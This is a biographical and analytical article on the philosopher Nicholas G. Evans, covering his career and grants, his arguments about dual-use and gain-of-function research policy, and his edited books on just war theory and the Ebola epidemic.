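# Nicholas G. Evans: the career and work of a philosopher of dual-use research and emerging technology

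## Education, academic posts and grants

Nicholas G. Evans is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who writes on the ethics of science and technology that bear on national security. He trained in Australia, first as a physicist and then as a philosopher. According to his UMass Lowell faculty profile, *Nicholas Evans*, he is known mainly for his work on dual-use research in the life sciences. He has also written on epidemics, war, self-driving cars and the enhancement of soldiers.

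Dual-use research can be used for good or harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads between mammals may help people design a vaccine or a weapon. In *Dual-Use Bioethics*, a report for a Wellcome Trust project, Evans (2010) distinguishes this meaning from another, in which "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. The two meanings differ because a vaccine for troops is military but harmless, and a bioterrorist may well be a civilian.

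Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. In the debate that Evans joined, the term mainly means experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (2025) sets out the category of "dangerous" gain-of-function research that US policy now has. The category covers work with any pathogen or toxin that aims at one or more of seven outcomes, all taken from earlier dual-use policies, and that could have significant consequences for society.

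Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a torn glove, while biosecurity is protection against people who would steal or misuse organisms, or misuse what biologists know about them. Pillai, Morse and Bakanidze (2026) make much the same distinction in *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025*.

A search for Evans also turns up two other scholars. One, Sam Weiss Evans, works on biotechnology governance too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sam Weiss Evans*, he advises that organisation on biosecurity and came to it from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and, before that, Harvard. The other, the linguist Nicholas Evans, has ties to the Australian National University, where the philosopher took his doctorate.

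### From plasma physics to philosophy

Evans took an honours degree in physics at the University of Sydney. His Lowell profile dates it to 2006, while his author page at The Conversation, which lists more of his early jobs, gives 2007. Before leaving physics, he published a 2006 paper in *Physics of Plasmas* on the motion of ions in an electrostatic confinement device, and he worked as a laboratory tutor at Sydney until 2008.

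Evans told UMass Lowell years later that a guest lecture had changed his direction. The speaker was Kaname Ikeda, then the nominee for director-general of ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Someone asked why ITER had not taken a different path. Ikeda answered that the other path would have required scientists to do research that could contribute to nuclear weapons, and that he would not do it. Evans recalled losing interest in what scientists were doing and becoming "more interested in their reasons for doing it". He added a second major in the history and philosophy of science. The story is tidy and was told in hindsight, but the work he did next fits it.

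That work took him to Canberra, where he was a research assistant at Charles Sturt University from 2008 to 2013 and completed his doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) in 2013. He was based at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, a research centre with a presence at both universities. At the ANU he also tutored in philosophy and coordinated a master's programme in professional and applied ethics.

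In his thesis, *The dual-use dilemma: lessons from nuclear science*, Evans asked whether censorship of dual-use research is ever permissible. He looked for answers in nuclear science, a field with a long record of secrecy that he thought the biologists' debate had neglected. The ANU's catalogue record lists no supervisor. By the time he graduated, he had also compared biology with nuclear science in his report for the Wellcome Trust project and in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013).

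Evans was also interested in war while he was still a student, before he received defence funding. The Conversation lists a 2011 chapter on "neurowarfare", a 2012 article on how a war's chances of success bear on the roles of those who fight it, and *The Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, which he edited with Adam Henschke and Fritz Allhoff in 2013. That year he was an investigator on a grant from the ANU's National Security Centre to study the ethics of cyberwarfare.

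Evans was also a policy officer with the Australian Department of Health and with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Nicholas G. Evans*. It gives no dates for these jobs, but he presumably held them before he left Australia in 2014.

### Pennsylvania and Lowell

Evans spent the beginning of 2014 as a visiting fellow at Monash University's Centre for Human Bioethics in Melbourne. He was due to start a postdoctoral fellowship in the Department of Medical Ethics and Health Policy at the University of Pennsylvania that July, and he held it until 2016. The West African Ebola epidemic was then at its height, and he wrote an article for *Slate* rebutting a television report that Islamic State would soon smuggle the virus into the United States. The article led to a book on the epidemic, which he co-edited.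 In 2015 he held a fellowship in the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, run by the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore.

Evans moved to Lowell between the end of his Penn fellowship in 2016 and the summer of 2017. Webster (2017), in *Asst. Prof. Nicholas Evans to Lead $556,000 Study*, describes him as an assistant professor there in August 2017. The National Science Foundation project she covers had begun on 1 July, according to CPS-VO's *Standard Grant*, an archived project record. Federal agencies take months to review a proposal, so he more likely moved in the autumn of 2016. His early teaching at Lowell included a course on engineering and ethics, for students whose workload he remembered from his own training.

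In 2019, at least two years into his job at Lowell, he completed a master's degree in medical ethics at Penn, hence the "MSME" after his name.

Evans also held short fellowships and took part in policy meetings during these years. In June 2017 he was a biosecurity fellow at the National University of Singapore for SB7.0, an international meeting on synthetic biology. From September to December 2019 he was a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. During that stay he spoke at the centre on scientific freedom on 8 November, gave a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on 12 November, and briefed the British transport department's unit for autonomous vehicles on 14 November. By 3 December he was in Geneva for the annual meeting of states party to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. He had presented at a preparatory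 meeting for the treaty's review conference in 2016 and sat on a panel at its meeting of experts in July 2019.

Evans received his largest personal award in 2020, when the Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics, made him a Faculty Scholar for three years. The programme aims to help junior academics become leaders in their fields and win tenure (Webster, 2020, *Asst. Prof. of Philosophy Nicholas Evans Wins $209K Grant from Bioethics Institute*). The award came with three mentors from Lowell: the philosopher John Kaag, the security scholar James Forest and the plastics engineer Ramaswamy Nagarajan, who co-directed a university programme of research for the military. The project concerned experiments that enhance healthy soldiers. In it, "dual use" has the civilian-and-military meaning that Evans had set aside in 2010.

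Evans was probably promoted to associate professor in 2021. He was still an assistant professor in December 2020, and the biography on his profile, which lists a book as due "in late 2021", already calls him an associate professor.

### His present post

It is fairly certain that Evans is an associate professor in Lowell's philosophy department, and his profile still listed him as one in April 2026. It is less clear whether he still chairs the department.

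Evans was certainly chair for a time, probably from at least March 2023 to September 2024, and may or may not be now. Coupal (2023) calls him chair in *Interdisciplinary Research Funded by $3M DARPA Grant*, published in March 2023, as does Webster (2024) in *Philosophy, Criminal Justice Faculty Team Up on $4.2 Million in Defense Grants*, published in September 2024. The University of Pennsylvania's *Nicholas G. Evans* listed him as chair in December 2025, above a biography that dates from 2021. A UMass Lowell faculty directory also lists him as chair, but its titles may be old, since it gives the dean of the Honors College a lower rank than she held in September 2025. His own profile doesn't mention the post.

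A second conflict, over where Evans works at Lowell, looks like the result of a printing error, not a change of department. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025), on which Evans is the last author, places him in Lowell's Department of Political Science. UMass Lowell's *Political Science Faculty*, as of three months earlier, does not include him, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still listed his work under the philosophy department in June 2026. The paper's affiliations are also unreliable in general, since they put the University of Georgia and Georgia Southern University in Lowell.

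### Grants and collaborators

Evans's profile lists five grants and covers his work only until about 2021. The last three rows of the table come from university news stories by Coupal and Webster. Neil Shortland led the 2023 project, with Evans as a team member, and the smaller of the two 2024 awards, with Evans as a co-investigator.

| Funder | Years | Sum | Subject | Fellow investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
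| National Science Foundation | 2017–2020 | $556,650 | Ethical algorithms for self-driving cars | Xie, Furey |
| Davis Educational Foundation | 2019–2022 | $293,710 | Engineering education | Willis, Mack, Hansen |
| Max Planck Society | 2019 | €50,000 | Deliberate release of genetically modified viruses | Reeves, Voneky, Beck, Jeramais |
| Greenwall Foundation | 2020–2023 | $209,749 | Enhancement of soldiers | None |
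| Department of Defense | 2021–2024 | $1,114,740 | Soldiers in the testing of neurotechnology | Shortland, Gross, Moreno |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Announced 2023 | $3 million, of which $1.2 million to Lowell | AI for hard emergency decisions | Shortland, Ma, Robinette, Yanco |
| Minerva Research Initiative (Army Research Office) | Announced 2024, for three years | $2.7 million | Predictions about AI and their use in policy | Shortland, researchers at the University of Sussex |
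| Minerva Research Initiative (Army Research Office) | Announced 2024, for three years | $1.5 million | Effects on soldiers of handing decisions to AI | Shortland, Robinette, Latham, Humberd |

Sources give slightly different figures for the Department of Defense grant. Perry (2020), in *Arie Perliger, Nicholas Evans/Neil Shortland Receive More Than $2M in Federal Money*, reports $1,112,804 and a project title about enhancements driven by artificial intelligence, while the title in the profile refers to "emerging neurotechnologies". The table also omits a second National Science Foundation project and an earlier Greenwall grant on dual-use neurotechnology, both of which Webster's 2020 story mentions without sums.

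The $2.7 million Minerva award and the four grants listed in dollars on Evans's profile total about $4.9 million, and close to four-fifths of that is defence money. These sums are for whole teams over several years, but readers of his work on soldiers should know that the military has paid for much of it.

Evans often works with the same people on these projects, and most of them have expertise that he, a philosopher trained in physics, lacks. His most frequent collaborator is Shortland, a forensic psychologist who directs Lowell's Center for Terrorism and Security Studies. Shortland studies how people decide under pressure when every option is bad, and he contributes the experiments. One of his tools puts volunteers through simulated emergencies and measures how their traits and values affect their choices. He and Evans have also written together on countering violent extremism as a problem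 of public health ethics.

Michael Selgelid, a specialist in public health ethics and infectious disease, worked with Evans on dual-use research. He had co-written a book on the dual-use dilemma in biology by 2008 and was directing the Monash centre around the time Evans visited. In 2019 he and Evans published a paper with Robert Simpson on how to reconcile regulation of dual-use research with scientists' autonomy. Jonathan Moreno is a professor of medical ethics at Penn whose work connects medicine with national security. He wrote with Evans and Dominic Sisti on the complicity of psychologists and scientists in torture, and later joined the Department of Defense project.

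The profile lists the fourth investigator on that project only as "Gross". This is probably Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, who writes on medical ethics in war. He would suit the study, which Evans told Perry would cover the Israeli military as well as the American and English ones.

Evans worked on the ethics of the self-driving car project with Heidi Furey, then a lecturer in Lowell's philosophy department, and Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University. Yuanchang Xie handled the transport engineering, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific did the public health modelling.

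Blake Hereth, an ethicist at Western Michigan University's medical school, is the first author of the 2025 paper. It reports a structured exercise in which 33 participants proposed and scored issues that AI-enhanced soldiers might raise. Moreno, Shortland and Henschke are among its co-authors. Hereth has also written with Evans on how the warfighter, the US military's word for a service member who may see combat, is likely to change. Henschke, now at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, has also studied when a soldier's consent to enhancement is free.

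## Work on dual-use research in biology

Much of Evans's writing on dual-use research goes back to a dispute about bird flu. In 2011, teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Erasmus University in the Netherlands were about to publish papers on versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In nature, people caught H5N1 from birds but did not pass it on to each other in any sustained way. That was fortunate, because the virus was often fatal. In *Dual-Use and Infectious Disease Research*, Evans (2020) reports that it killed 52% of people in 854 recorded cases, compared with roughly 2.5% for the influenza of 1918.

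The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, reviewed the papers and recommended that the journals leave out the genetic sequences and key methods. Supporters of the work said it would help health agencies watch for dangerous mutations and prepare vaccines. Critics thought the same details would help someone make the virus.

The advice to redact the papers did not last. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), both former board members, write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that US rules made redaction unworkable. Under a 1985 directive, the government could either classify basic research or let scientists publish it, and the two teams had already done their work in the open. According to Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, the board reviewed revised versions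 in 2012 and voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

Many scientists had seen the first advice as a threat to scientific freedom. Evans was less troubled, and argued in "Great expectations" (2013; abstract on PhilArchive) that appealing to scientific freedom was not enough to defeat the case for censoring the two papers. This left open how strong that case was, and much of his later work is about how to judge it.

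### Lessons from nuclear science

A 2004 report by the US National Research Council gave biologists a reason to think that nuclear history could teach them little. It pointed out that bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are costly to make and are kept at a few military sites, whereas pathogens occur in nature, reproduce and are present in many ordinary laboratories. Controls on materials, the main tool against the spread of nuclear weapons, would therefore do little in biology. In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Evans accepted these differences but thought that the report had compared pathogens with the wrong nuclear material.

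Evans preferred to compare pathogens with radioactive substances that cannot power a nuclear bomb but can poison people or contaminate a large area. Hospitals and factories use such substances, so nobody can lock them all away. In 1987 two men stole a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned hospital site in Goiânia, Brazil. An American teenager, David Hahn, collected so much radioactive material from household goods that the government had to clean up after him. Evans expected similar trouble in biology as amateurs gained access to cheap equipment. In a later paper, he and Selgelid argued that "open-source biology", whose practitioners share methods as freely as some programmers share code, may be hard to govern because those practitioners are so committed to openness.

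The nuclear comparison fits a small anthrax attack better than an escaped H5N1 virus, because stolen caesium, unlike a pandemic virus, does not multiply. Evans did choose his examples with individuals and small groups in mind.

He also took two warnings from the history of nuclear secrets. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot to keep quiet about evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi agreed on condition that others did the same, but Joliot refused, and the results were published by May. In September the German military began to look into a nuclear weapon. Evans concluded that voluntary restraint is weak because one scientist can undo it. Forty years later the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. The author wanted a public debate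 about nuclear secrecy, and Evans used the case to show how a government can abuse its control over information.

The chapter ends with four recommendations. Governments should expect controls on objects and information to go out of date and determined people to get round them. Neither scientists nor governments should have sole control over what gets published. Finally, education should reach the public as well as scientists, partly because friends and relatives may be the only people who see what an amateur is doing. Evans conceded that none of this was particularly controversial. The recommendations also give an editor little help in deciding whether to publish a particular paper.

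### From a laboratory result to a vaccine

In *Dual-use decision making*, Evans (2015) starts from the usual way of measuring how much good or harm a piece of research could do, which is to multiply the likelihood of each possible use by the value of its outcome, counting harms as negative, and add up the results. Evans keeps this calculation but thinks it obscures the people and institutions between a laboratory result and its use.

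For the bird flu experiments to lead to better vaccines, as claimed, scientists first have to keep studying the virus and publish what they find. Developers then have to turn the findings into a vaccine and test it several times for safety and efficacy. Next, manufacturers must produce it, someone must buy, ship and store it, and doctors, nurses and pharmacists must give it to patients. Health authorities run a vaccination campaign, epidemiologists track uptake and side effects, and regulators keep monitoring the vaccine after it goes on sale.

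Evans calls this a collective action because the participants respond to one another and work towards the same end, even if their motives differ. A failure at one point can deprive everyone of the benefit. He saw at least two weak points for pandemic flu: manufacturers might not be able to make enough vaccine, and the vaccine might not reach the developing countries where pandemic strains were most likely to arise.

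One could include these steps in the usual calculation by multiplying their probabilities. If a benefit depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting the benefit is only about 33%. Evans accepts that this is possible in principle, but he notes that people overrate benefits that are close to them, as a scientist may overrate the pleasure of research. He also objects to treating the steps as matters of chance, because they are roles that people and institutions fill well or badly, and one can ask who is responsible for them.

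Misuse tends to depend less on collective action. A state weapons programme does require it, but terrorists would more likely use published science without the scientists' cooperation. Evans calls the value of protection against them positional, meaning that its worth to one party depends on another party lacking something, in this case the ability to cause mass harm. For example, a police investigation of a bioterrorist plot succeeds only if the plotters fail. Some measures have both kinds of value. A laboratory's code of conduct, for instance, promotes good science and helps deter malicious or reckless work.

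If Evans is right, a government has options besides censoring research at publication. It could change how it funds science, build security into scientific institutions, or spend more on forensics and disease surveillance.

Evans made the point about benefits more forcefully in his 2020 chapter. He complained that advocates of new biology treat its benefits as likely and its harms as speculative, although a weapon also takes a lot of work to develop. For an engineered pandemic virus, the benefits are more speculative than the harms, since the virus could do harm simply by escaping, while a vaccine still has to go through all the steps above. He also asked whether a benefit should count when governments could deliver it but probably won't, and did not settle on an answer.

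Nicholas Evans also argued that the benefits of research do not reach everyone. In a 2017 comment on an article by Sam Weiss Evans, printed in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s "Boundaries for Biosecurity", he wrote that decisions about life-saving research are always decisions about whose lives to save. He observed that Americans lose as many years of life to migraine as to HIV/AIDS, yet funding for the two differs more than a hundredfold.

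### Laboratory accidents

In 2014 the debate turned from deliberate misuse to accidents. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention potentially exposed about 70 employees to anthrax. It also sent the Department of Agriculture a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with a lethal strain. Researchers there discovered the contamination when their poultry began to die. Then a laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government paused funding for 18 gain-of-function projects on influenza, SARS and MERS. Evans was among the scholars who had pressed for action. He was a founding member of the Cambridge Working Group, which issued a statement on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens.

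There was also a practical reason to concentrate on accidents. Selgelid's ethics paper for the government's review, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), suggests that the risks of accidents may be easier to assess than those of malicious use.

The ethical argument drew on the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of ethics for experiments on people. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took two conditions from it. An experiment that endangers human life must promise humanitarian benefits that sufficiently offset the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them. Flu experiments on ferrets have no human subjects, but in a 2015 paper with Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Meira Levinson, Evans argued that these principles should also cover some research without human subjects.

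This seems right for experiments that could start a pandemic. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the people who would catch an escaped virus have not agreed to take part, and many of them might never benefit from the research. A later report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise calls for reviewers to consider the risk to bystanders, and says that the promise of knowledge alone cannot justify a risk to other people's lives. But reviewers also need to know what counts as a safer way to get the same benefit, and Evans thought the US government had got this wrong.

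### The "same question" rule

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause with a new framework for funding experiments on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent. A project must satisfy eight principles, including that independent reviewers find it scientifically sound, that its potential benefits justify its risks, and that the laboratory can do the work safely. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) objects to the fourth principle, which requires that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at lower risk.

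Evans doubts that any experiment would fail the principle, strict as it sounds. He argues that in the life sciences, changing the method usually changes the question. Suppose a team wants to find the exact mutations that let one strain of flu spread between mammals. A safer study might estimate which kinds of mutation are likely across many strains. That study could be just as valuable for public health, but it answers a slightly different question, so it does not count as an alternative and the riskier experiment passes. Evans allows for exceptions, though he thinks they are rare. For example, a team that wants to know whether a viral protein binds to human receptors could use a weakened virus, or perhaps no live virus at all.

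This reading is very literal, and a sensible reviewer could interpret "the same question" more loosely. But a rule is poor if it works only when reviewers ignore its wording. Evans considers four ways to defend the rule.

One might object that officials should not guess which scientific questions are most worth asking, and should let a project go ahead if it is sound and its benefits outweigh its risks. Evans replies that funders already choose between questions, and that defenders of gain-of-function work rely on what it will lead to, such as vaccines or better surveillance, so other ways of reaching those ends must matter too. He cites an analysis by Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also worked on his self-driving car project. Gryphon found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and for 3 of 13 for the coronaviruses that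 cause SARS and MERS. Evans treats these numbers as low. A virologist could fairly reply that 9 of 24 is more than a third, and that a count of goals does not show how much each one matters.

Scientists might also claim a right to choose their own questions, regardless of the benefits. Evans agrees that scientific freedom is valuable for its own sake. But society already limits that freedom to protect others, as in experiments on people, and he thinks asking scientists to choose the less dangerous of several related questions would limit it only a little more.

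Another defence relies on the advisory board's 2016 recommendations, on which the government based its principles. The board wanted reviewers to consider methods that give "the same or very similar information". Evans answers that similarity depends on what one wants to know. Someone who wants to catalogue individual viruses and look for their exact mutations in the wild has few other experiments to choose from. Other methods may be better for someone who wants to know which mutations are likely to arise in nature, since a change that works in the laboratory may never occur outside it. In any case, the government's final wording refers to methods that address the same question and omits "very similar".

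The last defence is that the rule on alternatives hardly matters as long as officials require benefits to outweigh risks by a large enough margin. Evans responds with an invented example of two experiments that might each lead to a vaccine but might also start a pandemic.

| | Gain-of-function experiment | Alternative experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a vaccine | 90% | 90% |
| Lives the vaccine would save | 10 million | 9.9 million |
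| Chance of a pandemic | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Lives the pandemic would cost | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Expected net lives saved | 8,900,000 | 8,909,000 |

Both experiments do far more good than harm in expectation, so both would pass. Only a comparison shows that the alternative is better, by 9,000 expected lives (Evans gives about 9,090, a small error). Its weaker vaccine would save 90,000 fewer lives in expectation, but it would avoid 99,000 expected deaths from a pandemic.

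The example shows why one should compare options, but its result depends on a more precise estimate than anyone can make. If the chance of a pandemic were below about 0.0091% instead of 0.01%, the gain-of-function experiment would be the better option.

Evans suggests three remedies, which agencies could combine. They could broaden the fourth principle so that reviewers consider a reasonable range of sound experiments that serve the same aims. They could write the comparison into the principle on risks and benefits, though he admits that reviewers might then stop taking alternatives seriously. They could also fund studies that compare types of experiment to build up a kind of case law, and he offers two cases as a start. The first is a group of MERS studies that resumed soon after the 2014 pause because they aimed to develop an animal model of the disease. Evans thinks gain-of-function work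 might be justified there. The second, which he considers high-risk and unjustified, is an experiment that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, although nobody had ever recorded that virus in a mammal.

Under any of these remedies, reviewers would compare experiments by their aims. In 2020 Evans asked why the alternatives had to be experiments. A government might save more lives by spending the same money on disease surveillance, or even on road safety. This follows from his argument, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because a panel of virologists who can compare two flu studies has no obvious way to compare a flu study with spending on road safety.

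### The virologists' case

Evans's main opponents on this subject are Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, microbiologists at the University of Michigan and Johns Hopkins. In 2014 they and Don Howard argued that gain-of-function experiments provide a unique kind of knowledge, because other methods may suggest that a virus could become transmissible between mammals, but only a gain-of-function experiment can show that it could. Evans published a reply in the same journal that year.

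A month after his 2018 paper, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall set out their own rule, again in the same journal as Evans. They propose that the importance of a scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable. Health officials' need to know whether an animal virus could infect and spread among mammals can justify a gain-of-function experiment under safe conditions. By contrast, they see no medical importance in giving HIV a new means of transmission. Mammals carry at least 320,000 viruses by one estimate, and Imperiale and Casadevall regard knowledge as the best defence against those that will one day infect people. They worry that the long controversy is putting young scientists off the field.

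They also give a reason to doubt that Evans's comparisons are workable. Nobody can measure the value of research while it is going on, and experts disagree about the risk. Some think a serious accident is likely soon, while others put the probability near zero.

The two sides are closer than their heated debate suggests. Evans also thinks that an experiment to make HIV airborne would be too dangerous, and both sides want scientists to be clear about what an experiment is for. But Imperiale and Casadevall think that a question's importance can justify the risk of studying it, while Evans would first ask whether a safer experiment on a related question could do the same good. Evans has the better argument here, because an important goal is no reason to take the more dangerous route to it. The uncertainty about benefits doesn't help the virologists much either, since it makes it equally hard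 to show that an experiment is worth its risks.

The virologists have a stronger point if no other experiment can provide the proof they want. But Evans has questioned how much the ferret experiments prove. In a 2024 paper, he and Charles Pence argued that the ferret does not easily meet the criteria for a good animal model, despite its long use in flu research. If so, the spread of a virus between ferrets is weaker evidence that it endangers people than the virologists suppose.

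The disagreement continued after the pandemic began. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought that COVID-19 had supported some arguments on both sides. In *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) report that a workshop for scientists with differing views found that this research is a very small fraction of all biological research. Strict rules would therefore not affect most biologists, though the research can still be dangerous.

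### Scientific freedom and censorship

Evans would allow censorship in some cases, but he still values scientific freedom highly. In his 2020 chapter he criticised US policy reports for treating this freedom mainly as a means to progress. He thinks it is also good in itself and may derive from freedom of speech and inquiry. Defending open science only for its results is also a weak argument, because physicists made rapid progress in classified laboratories.

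Evans would let governments change their funding priorities and, in acute cases, halt dangerous research or its publication, but not order scientists to work only on certain problems.

Evans's paper with Selgelid and Robert Simpson, published in a 2022 journal issue, discusses how a power to censor can be misused. The three accept that censorship seems justifiable in certain cases, because some dual-use research could have catastrophic applications. But they fear that regulators will use overly simple cost-benefit analysis to excuse excessive regulation, and they look for a remedy in the design of regulatory institutions. Their warning also applies to Evans's own vaccine example, which is a very simple cost-benefit analysis.

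Imperiale and Casadevall describe a case that shows how difficult these decisions are. In 2013 a journal received a report of a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. It published the report but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an antidote. Other scientists therefore couldn't verify the finding or start on countermeasures. Later work showed that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence had been a reasonable precaution, but it had delayed this discovery.

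### US policy since 2018

Evans's prediction that almost every experiment would pass the "same question" rule remains mostly untested. Only four projects had gone through the government's special reviews by 2025, according to a study that Kelle and Dando cite. Surveys of biosafety professionals suggest that far more work of this kind is under way.

Another rule has weakened. In 2013 the government would fund experiments to make H5N1 transmissible only if such a virus could evolve naturally. Evans noticed that the 2017 principles required only that the pathogen be a "credible" source of a future pandemic, which might allow research on engineered threats. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that did not require a natural origin.

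That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump, who believes that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He gave officials 120 days to produce a new system with independent oversight and enforcement. Agencies had begun to carry out the order by the middle of the year, but in January 2026 Kelle and Dando were still unsure whether it would bring the intended change.

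Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, opposed a ban on gain-of-function research, partly because other countries could continue it. They would instead have reviewers check in advance that such research is the only way to achieve a critical public health goal, which is close to the test Evans wants. In their next sentence, however, they ask whether there are other viable ways of "answering the same question", the wording that Evans criticised in 2018.

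Evans does not seem to have published a response to the order. In his 2020 chapter, he supports moratoria when the risks of research outweigh its benefits. But in his 2018 paper, he calls for officials to compare each experiment with its alternatives, and a halt to a whole category of research does not involve that comparison.

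## Books on war, epidemics and public health emergencies

Much of Evans's work on biology concerns when a government may limit scientists' freedom to protect public safety, and his books on war and epidemics concern a similar question about everyone else's freedom. He co-edited a handbook on the ethics of war in 2013 and a collection on Ebola in 2016, and later combined the two subjects in his own book, *War on All Fronts* (2023).

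### Just war theory

Just war theory covers when going to war is permissible and how people may fight one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it between realism and pacifism. Realists doubt that morality applies to war, pacifists think war is wrong, and just war theorists try to justify at least some wars and to limit them.

Just war theory traditionally has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to fight. A state needs a just cause, such as defending itself against an invasion, and the war must be proportionate, meaning that the good it does has to be worth the harm. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during the war and rules out, for example, deliberate attacks on civilians, even by an army that is right to resist an invasion.

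In the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, Allhoff, Evans and Henschke (2013) wanted to look beyond these two parts, and beyond the states and soldiers that theorists usually have in mind. The 29 essays cover subjects including child soldiers, private contractors, terrorism, drones and cyberwarfare. Four are about *jus post bellum*, or justice after a war. Another, by S. Brandt Ford, is about *jus ad vim*, the ethics of force short of war, such as a single air strike. Evans later applied both ideas to epidemics.

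Reviewers liked the handbook's range but disagreed about its depth. Parry (2015), in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, wrote that some of the essays were the first sustained treatment of their subject that he knew of. But he found the arguments too short. One contributor takes barely a page and a half to defend the claim that civilians who benefit from an injustice can become legitimate targets. Parry also complained of a "checklist" approach, in which contributors apply general principles to cases, when he thought the most interesting debate was about what the principles should be. Erwin (2017) had no such reservations in the *Naval War College Review*, and called the handbook one of the best additions to the subject in many years.

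### *Ebola's Message*

*Ebola's Message* grew out of Evans's *Slate* article arguing against a Fox News affiliate's report that Islamic State would bring the virus into the United States from Mexico. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), many Americans believed that Islamist terrorists and people carrying Ebola were crossing the Mexican border, although there was no evidence for this.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact quoted Evans in October 2014 on why Ebola outbreaks could be contained. He explained that where everyone is at risk, each patient infects two other people on average, but patients are infectious only when they have symptoms, which gives a country with a developed health system plenty of chances to stop the spread. The arithmetic supports him, since an outbreak in which each patient infects two others doubles with every round of infection but dies out if health workers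 prevent more than half of those infections. With Ebola, they can do this by isolating people as soon as they fall ill.

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had far weaker health systems. By October 2015 the Ebola epidemic had infected 28,575 people and killed 11,313. Evans, Smith and Majumder (2016) edited *Ebola's Message*, which had 23 contributors, including the three editors. Tara C. Smith taught epidemiology at Kent State University, and Maimuna Majumder was a doctoral student at MIT who also worked in a computational epidemiology group.

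Evans told UMass Lowell that the book was a "course in a book" for people who deal with outbreaks. He had seen public health workers clash with clinicians, clinicians with bioethicists, bioethicists with virologists, and all of them with journalists. He hoped they would respond better next time if they understood each other's work. The early chapters explain the virus, describe treatment in West Africa and in rich countries, and discuss mathematical models of the epidemic. A leader of Médecins Sans Frontières also contributed an essay. Two other contributors, the political scientists Laura Seay and Kim Yi Dionne, had already linked Americans' fear of Ebola to its origins in black Africa.

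One of the book's ethical questions, whether to run clinical trials during an outbreak, shows how these conflicts arise. A doctor trying to save lives may want to give every dying patient an experimental drug, while a researcher with the same aim may want to withhold it from some of them, because without a comparison group nobody can tell whether it works.

The book received favourable reviews in *Nature*, according to Evans's University of Pennsylvania biography, which is not a neutral source. The publisher released a paperback in 2024.

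### Health security and the war metaphor

The American panic over Ebola was an extreme case of a common way of thinking. Health security is the treatment of infectious disease as a matter of national or global security. According to *Military responses to COVID-19, emerging trends in global civil-military engagements*, it became prominent in global health policy in the early 2000s, though American biodefence advocates had spoken of disease in these terms since the 1990s. In 2000 the UN Security Council deemed HIV/AIDS a threat to international peace and security. (The publisher of *Ebola's Message* is therefore wrong to credit the Ebola epidemic with the Council's first involvement in public health.)

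Calling a disease a security threat often makes it a higher priority, but it also tends to bring soldiers and security agencies into health work. *Framing health and foreign policy* traces the idea that disease threatens security back to at least the fourteenth century, when epidemics threatened rulers and elites. The response often strengthened states but undermined their citizens' trust in them.

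*Dimensions of Health Security* distinguishes between security *from* threats and security *to* do or have something, such as a life in good health. A government that thinks only of the threat may close a border and do nothing more. If it also thought of people's health, it would have to consider what happens to those on the other side.

Evans accepts that a disease can threaten national security, but he urges readers to give up the metaphor of war, which many leaders used for COVID-19. *War on All Fronts* came out in May 2023, eleven days after the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over. The book is free to download. Davies (2024), of the University of Sheffield, reviewed it in *Bioethics*.

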